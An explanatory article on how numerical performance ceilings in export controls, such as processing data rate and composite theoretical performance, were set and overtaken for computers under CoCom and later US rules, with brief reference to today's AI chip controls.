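# Performance ceilings in technology export controls: how numerical limits on computers, encryption and chips were set, evaded and overtaken

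## What a performance ceiling is and how export law uses one

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission, called a license, before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Many of these laws set a performance ceiling, a number above which a product is controlled. A government may control computers above a stated speed, encryption software with keys above a stated length, or missiles that fly beyond a stated range. Exporters may have little chance of getting a license for an item above the ceiling, while items below it can be exported freely, or at least more easily. Western governments used ceilings against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and the United States now uses them to limit which artificial intelligence (AI) chips China can buy.

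Ceilings matter most for dual-use technology, meaning goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. A government can control all artillery shells because their purpose is plainly military. Computers are harder to control because the machine that helps design a warhead may differ from one that runs a payroll only in speed. A ceiling lets a government block sales of the fast computers while exporters keep the large civilian market for slower ones.

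Governments wanted to split products by performance because of the strategy behind the Cold War controls. In *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, Wallerstein and Snyder trace that strategy to the early 1950s, when the NATO countries decided that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons and would rely on better technology instead. They argue that this choice committed the alliance both to keeping the technology from its adversary and to producing new generations of it to stay ahead. The controls therefore protected a lead in technology that kept advancing, so a figure that marks off advanced technology in one year may describe ordinary technology a few years later.

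### The bodies that write the lists

Governments publish lists of the items they control and negotiate many of the entries together. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran the Western embargo on communist states from 1949 to 1994. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes CoCom as an informal body without a treaty, whose members followed licensing rules they had adopted unanimously.

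Its voluntary successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. It has 42 participating states, up from 33 at the founding, according to *General Debate Statement* by the head of its secretariat (Molnár, 2026). The states revise the common lists every year by consensus, and each then applies them through its own law. Both Russia and the United States are participants, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, so consensus can be hard to reach.

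The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal understanding that the G7 countries formed in 1987. It has 35 members and covers rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of the weapons and other defense articles on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002, handles dual-use items and keeps the Commerce Control List. Each entry on that list has a five-character code. In 3A001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits identify the reason for control and the particular entry. An item that fits no entry is classed as EAR99 and usually needs no license.

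Whether the sale of a listed product needs a license also depends on where it is going, why it is controlled and whether an exception applies. *Part 738*, the chapter of the US regulations in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains the list, works through an imaginary case. An exporter wants to send a product worth $10,000 to Chad, and the product fits an entry that BIS controls for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up Chad in the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries against reasons for control, and finds a mark under national security but none under anti-terrorism. That one mark means the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. The entry's exception for low-value shipments stops at $5,000, so the exporter has to check the terms of another exception. According to BIS's *Part 730*, which introduces the regulations, only a relatively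 small percentage of the exports they cover require a license application.

### The four elements of a ceiling

A ceiling has four elements: the quantity measured, the number, the unit to which the number applies, and the destinations covered. Under the missile regime's best-known rule, members exercise the greatest restraint over exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. A government following the guidelines starts from a strong presumption that it will refuse such an export. The quantities are payload and range, and the numbers are 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers. The unit is a complete system, although members treat major subsystems such as rocket stages and engines just as strictly. The rule covers exports to all countries, including other members.

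Governments worry about what a buyer might do with a product, such as simulate a weapon or break a code. Inspectors cannot measure that by examining the product, so officials always use a stand-in, a property of the product that tends to go with the feared use. Some properties are simple to state, such as the number of bits in an encryption key. Computing power is harder to state, and regulators have tried several formulas for it, including processing data rate, composite theoretical performance, adjusted peak performance and, for AI chips, total processing performance.

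Choosing the number is a separate problem. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a late-1990s Stanford University study, sets out three premises that must hold for controls on fast computers to be effective. First, some problems of great national security importance must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without such machines. Second, some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. Third, the machines must have features that make control possible.

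The same reasoning applies to other products. A ceiling must be no higher than the performance that the dangerous uses require, or buyers can get what they need legally. It must also be no lower than the performance of goods sold by the million, because nobody can enforce a limit on those. Once mass-market goods are good enough for the dangerous uses, no ceiling can meet both conditions.

A performance ceiling can apply to one component, a whole machine, everything in a shipment or everything that one customer receives. CoCom had a separate list of items that its members could export only in specified quantities, set by value or by number of units. Most ceilings have no such quantity limit, so if a ceiling applies to each machine, a customer may buy any number of machines that fall below it.

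Whether a product needs a license depends as much on its destination as on its specifications. The same product can need a license for one country but not for its neighbor. Virtually all US exports to an embargoed destination such as Cuba require a license, regardless of performance.

### Why officials like numbers

A numerical limit lets exporters do much of the classification themselves. *Classify your item*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives a company three ways to classify its product: ask the manufacturer, work it out from the list, or request an official classification. Working it out is practical only if the entry contains something the company can check. BIS defends the length of its regulations by saying that technical parameters supply "precise, objective criteria", whereas broader wording would leave exporters more dependent on officials' interpretations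 and rulings. A number also helps officials, because there is one right answer to whether a product exceeds it, and two licensing officers working separately should both reach it.

Governments that disagree about how dangerous a buyer is may also find it easier to agree on a numerical limit, and each can then check whether the others' national rules include it. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) includes this consideration in its published criteria for choosing dual-use items. An item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The states also weigh foreign availability (whether a buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside the controls), whether they can control exports of the item effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can write "a clear and objective specification" of it. An item that is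 very useful to an army may still be a poor candidate for the list if nobody can describe it precisely enough. BIS adds that much of the detail in its own list comes from the multilateral ones, and that a shared text helps keep exporters in different countries on equal terms.

*Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans 2009) identifies three assumptions on which international cooperation over export controls depends: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, that they can control the movement of technology across borders, and that they can define the items. A numerical limit helps governments define the items, but does little to help them identify targets or control movement across borders.

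A performance ceiling is also the same for every buyer in a country, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Governments therefore add end-use controls, which depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with an item, as well as on its specification. In 2003 the Wassenaar states agreed to require authorization even for unlisted dual-use items going to countries under a binding United Nations arms embargo, when the exporter's government has given notice that the items may be for a military end use. The missile regime's members made similar "catch-all" controls compulsory for themselves the same year. These controls apply even to products far below any ceiling, but somebody has to judge what the customer intends, which a numerical limit doesn't require.

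### How a ceiling stops working

A ceiling can stop doing its job in five ways without anyone breaking the law:

- Ordinary products improve until they pass it.
- Makers design products that fall just below it.
- Buyers combine many items that are each below it.
- The measure stops tracking the capability that the government cares about.
- Buyers reach the capability without an export, for instance by building the product at home or renting time on a machine abroad.

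The list omits smuggling because it is a failure of enforcement, and it can be widespread even when the threshold is sensible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) even treats smuggling as a mildly good sign about the rule's definition. It argues that buyers of AI chips turned from legal workarounds to illegal ones after the US government revised its rule in 2023, which suggests that the revised rule covered the relevant chips. The paper generally holds that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still feasible. It acknowledges a standing objection that more efficient algorithms let developers reach a given level of AI capability with less computing power, so a fixed amount of computing represents more capability each year.

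*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more doubtful about the same controls. It argues that they assume governments can prevent restricted buyers from pooling weaker chips or getting equivalent computing through cloud services, but that nothing in the controls currently provides that ability. The two assessments are compatible, because a definition that applies to individual chips can cover every chip it should without limiting a buyer's total computing power.

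### How long a fixed number lasts

Of the five failures, the improvement of ordinary products is the easiest to predict. Suppose that performance doubles every T years and that a product today has a fraction f of the performance at the ceiling. After t years its successors have f × 2^(t/T) of that performance. They reach the ceiling when this equals 1, which gives

t = T × log₂(1/f).

If performance doubles every 18 months, a product at one-tenth of the ceiling will reach it in about five years, because a tenfold increase takes log₂(10), or roughly 3.3, doublings. A product at one-hundredth of the ceiling will take about ten years.

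By this formula, a modest increase does little to fix an outdated ceiling. Doubling the ceiling offsets 18 months of growth in performance. To keep it at ten times the performance of an ordinary product, regulators would have to raise it by about 59 percent every year.

Eighteen months is a realistic doubling time for AI hardware. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the datacenter chips that Nvidia, the dominant maker, released from the mid-2000s through 2025, and found that different properties of the same chips improved at very different rates. The last column below applies the formula to their doubling times.

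| Quantity measured | Doubling time (years) | Years from one-tenth of a ceiling to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | 4.8 |
| Operations per second on 32-bit numbers | 1.67 | 5.5 |
| Operations per second on 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 | 6.8 to 12.6 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | 10.9 to 11.3 |

On these figures, a ceiling on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, would last more than twice as long as a ceiling on 16-bit arithmetic. The choice of quantity therefore matters, but choosing one that grows slowly does not help if it has little to do with the capability in question.

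The calculation assumes steady doubling, which is not guaranteed. The Nvidia figures are also for expensive equipment whose release prices doubled about every five years, so a buyer with a fixed budget would reach the ceiling later than the table implies. But a buyer who can link ten of today's machines without losing performance can reach it now.

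## Computer limits under CoCom, 1949 to 1991

CoCom's founders agreed on its framework in November 1949 and began operating the embargo in January 1950, when there were hardly any computers to sell. Members brought computers under control in 1958, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025), which draws on Japanese, American, Chinese and European archives. They did so even though they were shortening the control list overall that year. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* estimates that they cut it from 181 items to 118 between March and July.

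CoCom members disagreed about which computers to control. At a meeting in November 1968, Gong writes, the British delegate proposed easing controls on machines that buyers did not intend for space exploration or weapons. The American delegate objected that communist states might use sophisticated computers to develop nuclear weapons and deliver missiles. The US delegation also wanted to keep every computer within CoCom's definition out of China. Britain and Japan wanted export markets for their young computer industries. By the 1970s, Cain writes in *Computers and the Cold War*, Washington kept Britain engaged in CoCom by letting it sell its slower computers in the East, while strictly controlling sales of faster ones. A limit on speed suited this arrangement because the United States led in fast machines.

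The managing director of Britain's International Computers Limited (ICL) told a parliamentary committee that Soviet customers often insisted on ordering items the embargo did not permit, so ICL was often unsure whether it had won an order. The Times of London reported his testimony in February 1970, and the CIA later kept the cutting in its file *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971). The same article carried unconfirmed reports that the Soviet Union had ordered five Burroughs B5500 computers, which would have been larger and faster than any the West had sold it before.

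American officials restricted an item if it had military uses and communist countries could not make it or get it elsewhere, according to *National Security and Export Controls* (Klitgaard, 1974), a RAND Corporation study that used large computers as its main case. Almost any computer has military uses, so officials still needed a way to decide which ones were worth restricting.

### From 8 to 32 million bits per second

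Officials measured computers by their processing data rate (PDR), roughly how many million bits of instructions and data a processor can work through in a second. On March 14, 1974, President Nixon raised the limit on computers that communist countries could buy under a simplified procedure from a PDR of 8 to 32. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), also gave China the same limits as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Above 32, officials were to review each sale separately and approve only "demonstrably peaceful applications."

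Sales of computers below 32 still came with conditions. Under an attachment to the order, which survives in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), CoCom would approve such a sale automatically 28 days after receiving the request, provided that the exporting government vouched for the buyer and the use. The seller had to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for less powerful models, and report on what the customer was doing with it. The buyer had to sign a statement promising peaceful use, access to the site and notice of any significant change.

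The attachment also limited memory and communications. A computer at the PDR 32 level could have no more than 4.72 million bits of internal memory, about 590 kilobytes, and its links to remote terminals could carry no more than 9,600 bits per second in total. Computers that communist factories built with Western magnetic storage equipment were limited to a PDR of 8 and half as much memory.

Two proposed sales to China show how US officials treated machines at the top of the range. In September 1975 an interagency board refused to let Burroughs sell China its B-7700, which the board considered too sophisticated. A year later President Ford approved the sale of a Control Data Cyber 172, which Gong considers about equally sophisticated. But the B-7700 had many possible uses, so US officials wanted strict inspections that China would not accept. The Cyber 172 was for processing seismic data in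 the search for offshore oil. France also wanted the sale, because Control Data's French subsidiary had the contract. Control Data settled the question of inspections by offering to keep a technician at the site for 18 months, and the Chinese agreed without giving him unrestricted access to the machine.

The White House approved the Cyber sale while acknowledging that the sale met neither the safeguards in the 1974 order nor the requirement to treat China and the Soviet Union alike. It said the case set no precedent. For powerful computers, then, officials used numerical limits to determine which procedure a sale went through, but decided the outcome on other grounds.

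CoCom's members usually approved requests for exceptions to the embargo. The value of the computer sales they approved this way rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests for exceptions of all kinds and turned down 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The low refusal rate probably understates the effect of the limits, because companies had little reason to apply for a license they did not expect to get.

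### The bands of 1984

CoCom stopped treating China and the Soviet Union equally after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States proposed favoring China, and Gong finds that the members had accepted the principle by spring 1980. CoCom then raised China's limits separately from the Soviet bloc's, and much further.

In July 1984, CoCom agreed on new rules for computer exports to the Soviet bloc. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984) put the new ceiling at a PDR of 48, which was 50 percent above the old one. The old ceiling must therefore have been 32, the figure from Nixon's order ten years earlier. Companies had begun selling personal computers to the public in the meantime.

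The new rules, in force from January 1985, sorted computers into bands by PDR (Mann, 1985, "Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports," *Aviation Week*). For computers with a PDR between 5 and 15, each government could license a sale on its own and report it to CoCom afterward. Between 28 and 48, CoCom had 30 days to review the sale and would lean toward approval if the buyer was acceptable. Above 48, all 15 members had to agree.

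US officials disagreed about what the top figure, 48, meant. The Defense Department called it a "red line" beyond which mainframes were effectively banned. Commerce Department officials replied that CoCom had explicitly rejected that idea and that 48 was an informal threshold for closer scrutiny. Defense also held that a single member's objection would stop a sale in the middle band, while Commerce was less certain. Even in the lowest band, governments were supposed to sell only to purely civilian buyers.

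Much of the agreement contained no numerical limits. It treated "ruggedized" computers more strictly and freed many that were "embedded" in other equipment, defining both terms in words. One Commerce official warned that the exemption for embedded computers could turn out to be an "empty box" because industry did not build machines the way the definition described. The effect on personal computers was clearer. Schrage reported in The Washington Post (*Computer Export Rules Due*, 1984) that the rules effectively freed the Apple IIe and the Commodore 64 but kept controls on the Macintosh and the IBM PC-AT.

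### How the rate was calculated

The fullest account of the processing data rate calculation comes from a critic of it, Vivian Lawrence of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a review sponsored by the Bureau of Export Administration, sets out definitions that had evolved over the previous 15 to 20 years.

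A processor had two rates. One was for fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the decimal point in a set place, and the other for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by storing an exponent with each. The PDR was the larger of the two:

PDR = max(B_fixed / t_fixed, B_float / t_float)

B is a weighted sum of the bits in an instruction and the bits in the operand (the number the instruction works on), and t is the time the operation takes. Only addition and multiplication counted, so a processor with no instructions for either had a PDR of zero.

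If the weights are set to one, a hypothetical processor with 32-bit instructions and 16-bit operands that takes a millionth of a second per operation has a rate of 48 million bits per second, exactly the 1984 ceiling. A processor that did the same operation in the same time with 16-bit instructions would have a rate of only 32 million bits per second. The measure therefore gave processors with longer instructions a higher rate even when they did no more arithmetic.

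Other conventions raised or lowered the figure. The execution time was the manufacturer's published time for the fastest eligible instruction, assuming that the instruction and the data were already in the computer's fastest memory. The calculation made no deduction for the time a processor often spends waiting for data from slower memory. The operand, on the other hand, was the shortest the machine could use, down to a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point work and 30 bits for floating-point. Many scientific calculations need longer numbers, as Lawrence points out, so the figure did not reflect a computer's unusual speed on those calculations, which were the kind the American delegates had worried about in 1968.

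By the late 1980s, disagreements over the PDR's definitions often produced different ratings for the same computer, although a numerical limit is supposed to give every official the same answer. The Defense Department drafted a handbook of worked examples to settle these disagreements, but Lawrence found inconsistencies in it. In one example, a computer accepted 16-bit numbers but converted them to 32 bits internally. The handbook counted 32 bits, and she thought 16 would have been just as reasonable. In another, a different assumption about how operations overlapped would have cut the calculated time for an addition by a quarter, raising the bits per second for that instruction by a third. She concluded that part of the definition "makes no sense" for machines that apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once.

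### Sixteen processors for China

The definitions did worst with computers that had more than one processor. If the processors shared a main memory, officials took the fastest one's rate in full and added 75 percent of the rate of each of the others:

Total PDR = R₁ + 0.75 × (R₂ + R₃ + … + Rₙ)

Officials rated processors separately if each had its own memory, however closely a network connected them. The regulations also defined a cumulative total for everything in a transaction, but not every licensing decision used it.

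Lawrence showed the consequence with the limits for China in the US regulations of October 1987. An exporter could get a license by meeting either of two pairs of limits:

- a total PDR of up to 155 million bits per second, with up to 72 million bits of main memory
- a total PDR of up to 100 million bits per second, with up to 134.5 million bits of main memory

Her first computer has sixteen processors connected in a network called a hypercube. Each has a PDR of 88 and its own 8 million bits of memory. Because the processors share no memory, the computer's PDR counts as 88. Its memory totals 16 × 8 = 128 million bits.

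Her second computer has two of the same processors, sharing 80 million bits of memory. Its total PDR is 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154.

| Computer | Against 155 and 72 | Against 100 and 134.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen processors with separate memories (rate 88, memory 128) | Rate within the limit, memory over | Both within the limits | License possible |
| Two processors sharing memory (rate 154, memory 80) | Rate within the limit, memory over | Rate over the limit, memory within | No license |

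China could therefore have bought the far more capable computer but not the smaller one. If officials had applied the shared-memory formula to the sixteen processors, the result would have been 88 + 15 × 66 = 1,078, seven times the rate of the computer they had to refuse. The smaller computer exceeded the first pair of limits only in memory, by just 8 million bits, or one megabyte.

The US government had revised the China limits by the time Lawrence published, and she used the example to show what was wrong with the definitions. As described earlier, buyers could get around a ceiling by combining items that were each below it, but in this case the seller could combine them and ship the result as a single machine. Clustering (linking many smaller computers so that they work as one larger machine) would do far more to undermine the limits of the 1990s.

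### Mass-produced computers overtake the limits

The National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the computer controls at the State Department's request and reported in December 1988. Its 17-member committee concluded that many computers had become commodities that were cheap, small, easy to transport and available from many makers. These qualities made them vital to the industry and "effectively uncontrollable," according to the report, as quoted in the Associated Press article *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer Exports* (Reppert, 1988). The committee wanted the government to publish a list of such products, exempt them from controls, at least for trade among CoCom members, and concentrate on supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips.

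Foreign availability was part of the argument. Markoff (1988) reported in *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, in The New York Times, that Taiwan and South Korea had growing computer industries and did not belong to CoCom, so their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. He also reported that designers could by then link ordinary 32-bit microprocessors to reach remarkable speeds. The committee's chairman, Seymour Goodman of the University of Arizona, said this was making supercomputers harder to control.

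CoCom's members then raised the limits several times in quick succession. Tech Monitor, a computer trade publication, reported an increase from 48 to 78 for the Soviet bloc and from 285 to 550 for China. The change came by May 2, 1990, when the White House (1990) referred to 550 as the existing limit for China, and probably after October 1987, when US regulations still set China's limit at 155.

On May 2, months after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, President George H. W. Bush proposed that CoCom lift controls on computers with a PDR of up to 275 for all destinations and give civilian buyers favorable treatment up to 550. The 275 limit was half of China's. Tech Monitor reported that CoCom adopted it in June and went beyond the rest of the proposal by letting companies apply, from July 1, for licenses to sell computers with a PDR of up to 1,000.

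The figures from 1974 to 1990 look like a single ceiling that kept rising, but they marked several different things.

| Date | PDR (million bits per second) | Destination | What the figure meant | Machines of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until March 1974 | 8 | Soviet bloc | Top of the simplified procedure | Burroughs B5500, reportedly on order for the Soviet Union in 1970 |
| From March 1974 | 32 | Soviet bloc and China | Top of the simplified procedure, with visits and signed assurances | Control Data Cyber 172, sold to China by special exception |
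| From January 1985 | 48 | Soviet bloc | Above it, every CoCom member had to agree | Some IBM 4300 models below it; the Digital VAX 11/782 possibly above |
| October 1987 | 155 or 100, depending on memory | China | Maximum for a license | Sixteen-processor hypercube, within the limit in Lawrence's example |
| By May 1990 | 78 and 550 | Soviet bloc (78), China (550) | Maximum that exporters could ship | Most VAX computers and Unix workstations, within China's limit |
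| May 1990, US proposal | 275 | All | No control below it | Most off-the-shelf personal computers |
| May 1990, US proposal | 550 | All, for civilian users | Favorable licensing below it | Some mainframes for banks and airlines |
| From July 1990 | 275 | Soviet bloc | No control below it | IBM AS/400, Digital MicroVAX 3000 |
| From July 1990 | 1,000, or 2,000 for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia | Soviet bloc | Companies could apply for a license; favorable consideration for the three countries | IBM 3090E and personal computers with Intel's 80486 chip, within 1,000 |

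The Burroughs and Control Data machines in the table show what communist buyers were ordering in the 1970s, but give little indication of the exact performance limit.

The fairest comparison is between the 1984 limit of 48 and the 1990 limit of 1,000, since each marked the most powerful computers that companies could hope to sell with ordinary permission. The limit rose about twentyfold in those six years, after rising by only half in the previous ten. Political change accounts for some of the increase, but computing prices were also falling fast. Computing power on a Sun Microsystems workstation cost about $10,000 per million instructions per second in 1985 and less than $750 in 1990, according to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991). The price therefore halved about every 16 months.

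The subpanel, seven of whose members had served on Goodman's earlier committee, proposed a test for when to give up controlling a product. A computer that met six of eight conditions would count as a commodity, which the subpanel called "inherently uncontrollable." The conditions included a price below $25,000, worldwide production of at least a million units, a volume of less than one cubic meter and makers in at least two countries outside CoCom. None of the eight concerned speed. The subpanel wanted to determine whether anyone could realistically control the product, which depends on the market for it. Personal computers with Intel's 80286 chip, the generation of the PC-AT that CoCom had kept under control in 1984, passed easily.

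The subpanel still wanted controls on supercomputers, which governments could track because makers sold few of them and had to keep servicing them. But it considered the American supercomputer threshold of 100 million floating-point operations per second obsolete. Experts expected desktop computers to pass that speed during 1991, which would increase the number of sites to police from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The subpanel preferred a threshold that would rise with the technology.

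In May 1991 CoCom's members agreed to replace their industrial list with a "core list," which took effect on September 1. The new list was half as long and freed most of the computers American companies had for export, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*. The White House attributed the overhaul to the changed strategic situation and to the spread of technologies, which was making the old lists obsolete. CoCom also stopped using the PDR to measure computers that year.

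### Whether the limits slowed Soviet computing

In *Study of the COCOM System*, a memorandum to Nixon, Johnson (1973) reported that all the agencies that ran the embargo considered it effective and a valuable contribution to deterrence, though they were not neutral judges.

Soviet computing fell behind. The National Research Council's 1988 report estimated the lag at five to ten years in many technologies. Soviet designers who visited the United States that summer said they were only then designing prototypes of 32-bit microprocessors and would need two more years to mass-produce them. American companies had been making such chips since 1984, so the Soviet Union was about six years behind on that product.

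It is much harder to say how much of the lag came from a ceiling on imported computers. The Soviet Union made only about 800 digital computers in 1970, according to a CIA memorandum on the industry. The agency's analysts judged Soviet designs at least a generation behind American ones, but they saw worse problems in mass production and in the training, maintenance and software that customers needed to use computers well. Goodman likewise blamed poor manufacturing and uneven quality, along with social and political factors, and buying a few faster machines abroad would not have fixed any of these problems.

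Cappiello's master's thesis on the 1960s, *Minding the Gap* (2010), gives the embargo a larger but less direct role. In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign computers and copies of them, and moved resources away from domestic designs. The decision came within months of an American move to allow licenses for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Cappiello argues that this offer made importing look cheaper than research, and that the Soviet Union thereby came to depend on technology its adversaries could withhold. On this account, partly relaxing the embargo may have harmed Soviet computing more than a complete ban would have. The timing fits this argument, but the Soviet leadership still made the choice, and Cappiello accepts that the country was unlikely to catch up in any case.

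The best evidence that Western controls had an effect concerns the technology for making computers. Nixon's 1974 order relaxed the restrictions on finished machines but kept those on production technology, and in 1984 the allies agreed to ban exports of computer-making technology, as the United States already did. By 1991, the National Academies' subpanel reported, the Soviets admitted that their microelectronics industry could no longer make the components needed to keep copying Western computers. A shortage of components and production facilities was also holding back their high-performance machines. An embargo on chip-making equipment should produce these problems, but bad management of the industry could also have caused them.

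Illegal trade also makes the ceiling's effect harder to judge, because a country that smuggled in the computers it most wanted would have been less constrained than the rules suggest. In December 1976 a White House economic official, William Gorog, wrote to the director of the CIA about Soviet efforts to obtain covertly what the 1974 order denied them. According to a background paper in the same CIA file, most enforcement cases of the time involved electronic equipment, chiefly computers, semiconductors and the machines for making them, and nearly 80 percent revealed illegal activity in Western Europe. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* even argues that the embargo taught the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse engineering.

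As the limits were relaxed and Western personal computers became available in the Soviet Union, the subpanel found, demand for Soviet-made ones "dropped precipitously." The embargo had denied Soviet customers better computers, but it had also protected Soviet manufacturers from competition.

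## Counting operations per second: computer limits from 1991 to 1998

CoCom's members replaced the processing data rate with composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They adopted it in June 1990, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study that influenced the later limits. The US government published the formula in February 1992. CTP fixed several of the faults Lawrence had found in the old measure, above all in its treatment of computers with many processors.

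### How composite theoretical performance works

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a revision of the US rules, contains a technical note that sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter begins with each computing element, typically one arithmetic unit, and works out its rate R in millions of operations per second. If t is the time of one operation in microseconds, then

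R = max(1/t_add, 1/t_multiply) for floating-point arithmetic

R = 1/(3 × t_add) for fixed-point arithmetic

A fixed-point addition therefore counts for only a third as much as a floating-point one. The exporter then multiplies R by a factor for word length, the number of bits in the numbers the element works on:

L = 1/3 + (word length)/96

The word-length factor was 1/2 at 16 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1 at 64 bits. If an element could handle several word lengths or both kinds of arithmetic, the exporter used the highest result as the element's theoretical performance (TP). Operations on longer numbers counted for more under this formula, unlike under the processing data rate.

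The last step combines the elements, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

For elements with separate memories, the weight C is 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd elements, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 for any after that. Connections slower than 20 megabytes per second reduce the weights in proportion, except for the first dozen elements if each is rated above 50 MTOPS. A separate formula applies to elements that share memory.

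A personal computer with Intel's 350-megahertz Pentium II chip makes a convenient example. In GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, put its rating at 408.33 MTOPS. The formula gives exactly that figure if the chip completes one floating-point operation per clock cycle on 80-bit numbers, the length that Intel's floating-point registers hold:

CTP = 350 × (1/3 + 80/96) = 350 × 7/6 = 408.33

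One 32-bit fixed-point addition per cycle would yield only 350/3 × 2/3, or about 78, so the floating-point figure is the one that counts.

A machine with sixteen of these processors, each with its own memory, would be rated at 408.33 × (1 + 15 × 0.75), or about 5,000 MTOPS. Under the processing data rate, Lawrence's sixteen-processor hypercube had counted as a single processor. The new weights still discounted large machines heavily, so 512 equal processors with fast connections would count as about 207.

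Under the note, exporters had to rate each computer on a local area network separately, so sixteen networked Pentium II machines in an office counted as sixteen computers of 408 MTOPS each. Without this rule, an ordinary office could have counted as a supercomputer site. But the rule also left the combined power of clusters out of the rating, and this became a much bigger problem after 1998.

CTP still measured best-case performance, based on the shortest execution times the manufacturer certified. Goodman and colleagues explain that its designers wanted a simple measure that did not depend on software and worked for many kinds of hardware. They also point out that the result leaves out communication between computers, which some military uses, such as command and control, mainly depend on.

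### From 12.5 to 1,500 MTOPS

In the early 1990s the US government had two main limits on computer exports. Computers above 12.5 MTOPS generally needed a license, and those at or above 195 MTOPS were classed as "supercomputers" and subject to special security conditions. These could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine, limits on who could use it, or software that recorded what it was doing.

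The supercomputer limit came from a 1984 arrangement between the United States and Japan, the only two countries that made supercomputers. For seven years the two governments listed the ten or so fastest computers by name. American officials also applied the controls to any new computer above 100 million floating-point operations per second, but they did not publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary. After Congress demanded a definition, the Commerce Department proposed a limit in December 1988 of 160 million, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. In January 1990 it proposed three thresholds instead. Neither proposal took effect before the two governments agreed on 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1991.

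Workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used, soon reached 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee complained to him that the company's products now exceeded the supercomputer limit.

The Clinton administration announced much higher limits on September 29, 1993. HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) reported that the two main limits, 194 MTOPS for general control and 2,000 for supercomputers, were exactly the ones industry lobbyists had requested during six weeks of meetings. Under the old limits, a company needed a license to export anything more powerful than a computer with a 33-megahertz Intel 486 chip, which a hobbyist could buy for about $1,000. The administration expected the change to remove the license requirement for $24 billion of exports.

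Part of the announcement depended on other governments, because CoCom's members had to agree to a further increase in the general limit and Japan had to agree to the new definition of a supercomputer. The Bureau of Export Administration's rule of February 24, 1994, shows how much they accepted.

| Limit (MTOPS) | Before September 1993 | Announced in September 1993 | In force from February 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
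| No individual license for most countries other than China and the former Soviet bloc | 12.5 | 194 at once | 1,000, or 500 for countries on a nuclear nonproliferation list |
| No individual license for almost any country, including China and the former Soviet bloc | 12.5 | 500, if CoCom agreed | 260 |
| Definition of a supercomputer | 195 | 2,000, if Japan agreed | 1,500 |

In the 1994 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that it had agreed on 1,500 with Japan, its partner in the supercomputer arrangement, and that the United States was still seeking 2,000. Later accounts sometimes treat the 2,000 limit as if it had taken effect in 1993. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, instead attributes the 1,500 figure to lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Both explanations could be true, since an agency that disliked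 the proposal to raise the limit to 2,000 would have welcomed Japan's reluctance.

CoCom dissolved in March 1994. The United States and Japan kept their supercomputer arrangement, but Western governments no longer had a body in which one could veto another's sale.

### The Stanford study's two bounds

Early in 1995 an interagency group chaired by the National Security Council ordered a review of the arrangement with Japan. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the Stanford study as part of that review. Seymour Goodman, who had chaired the National Research Council's 1988 committee, was the study's lead author. He and his colleagues had about three months. They wanted a method that officials could repeat every year, so that a new limit would no longer depend on how much pressure the industry applied.

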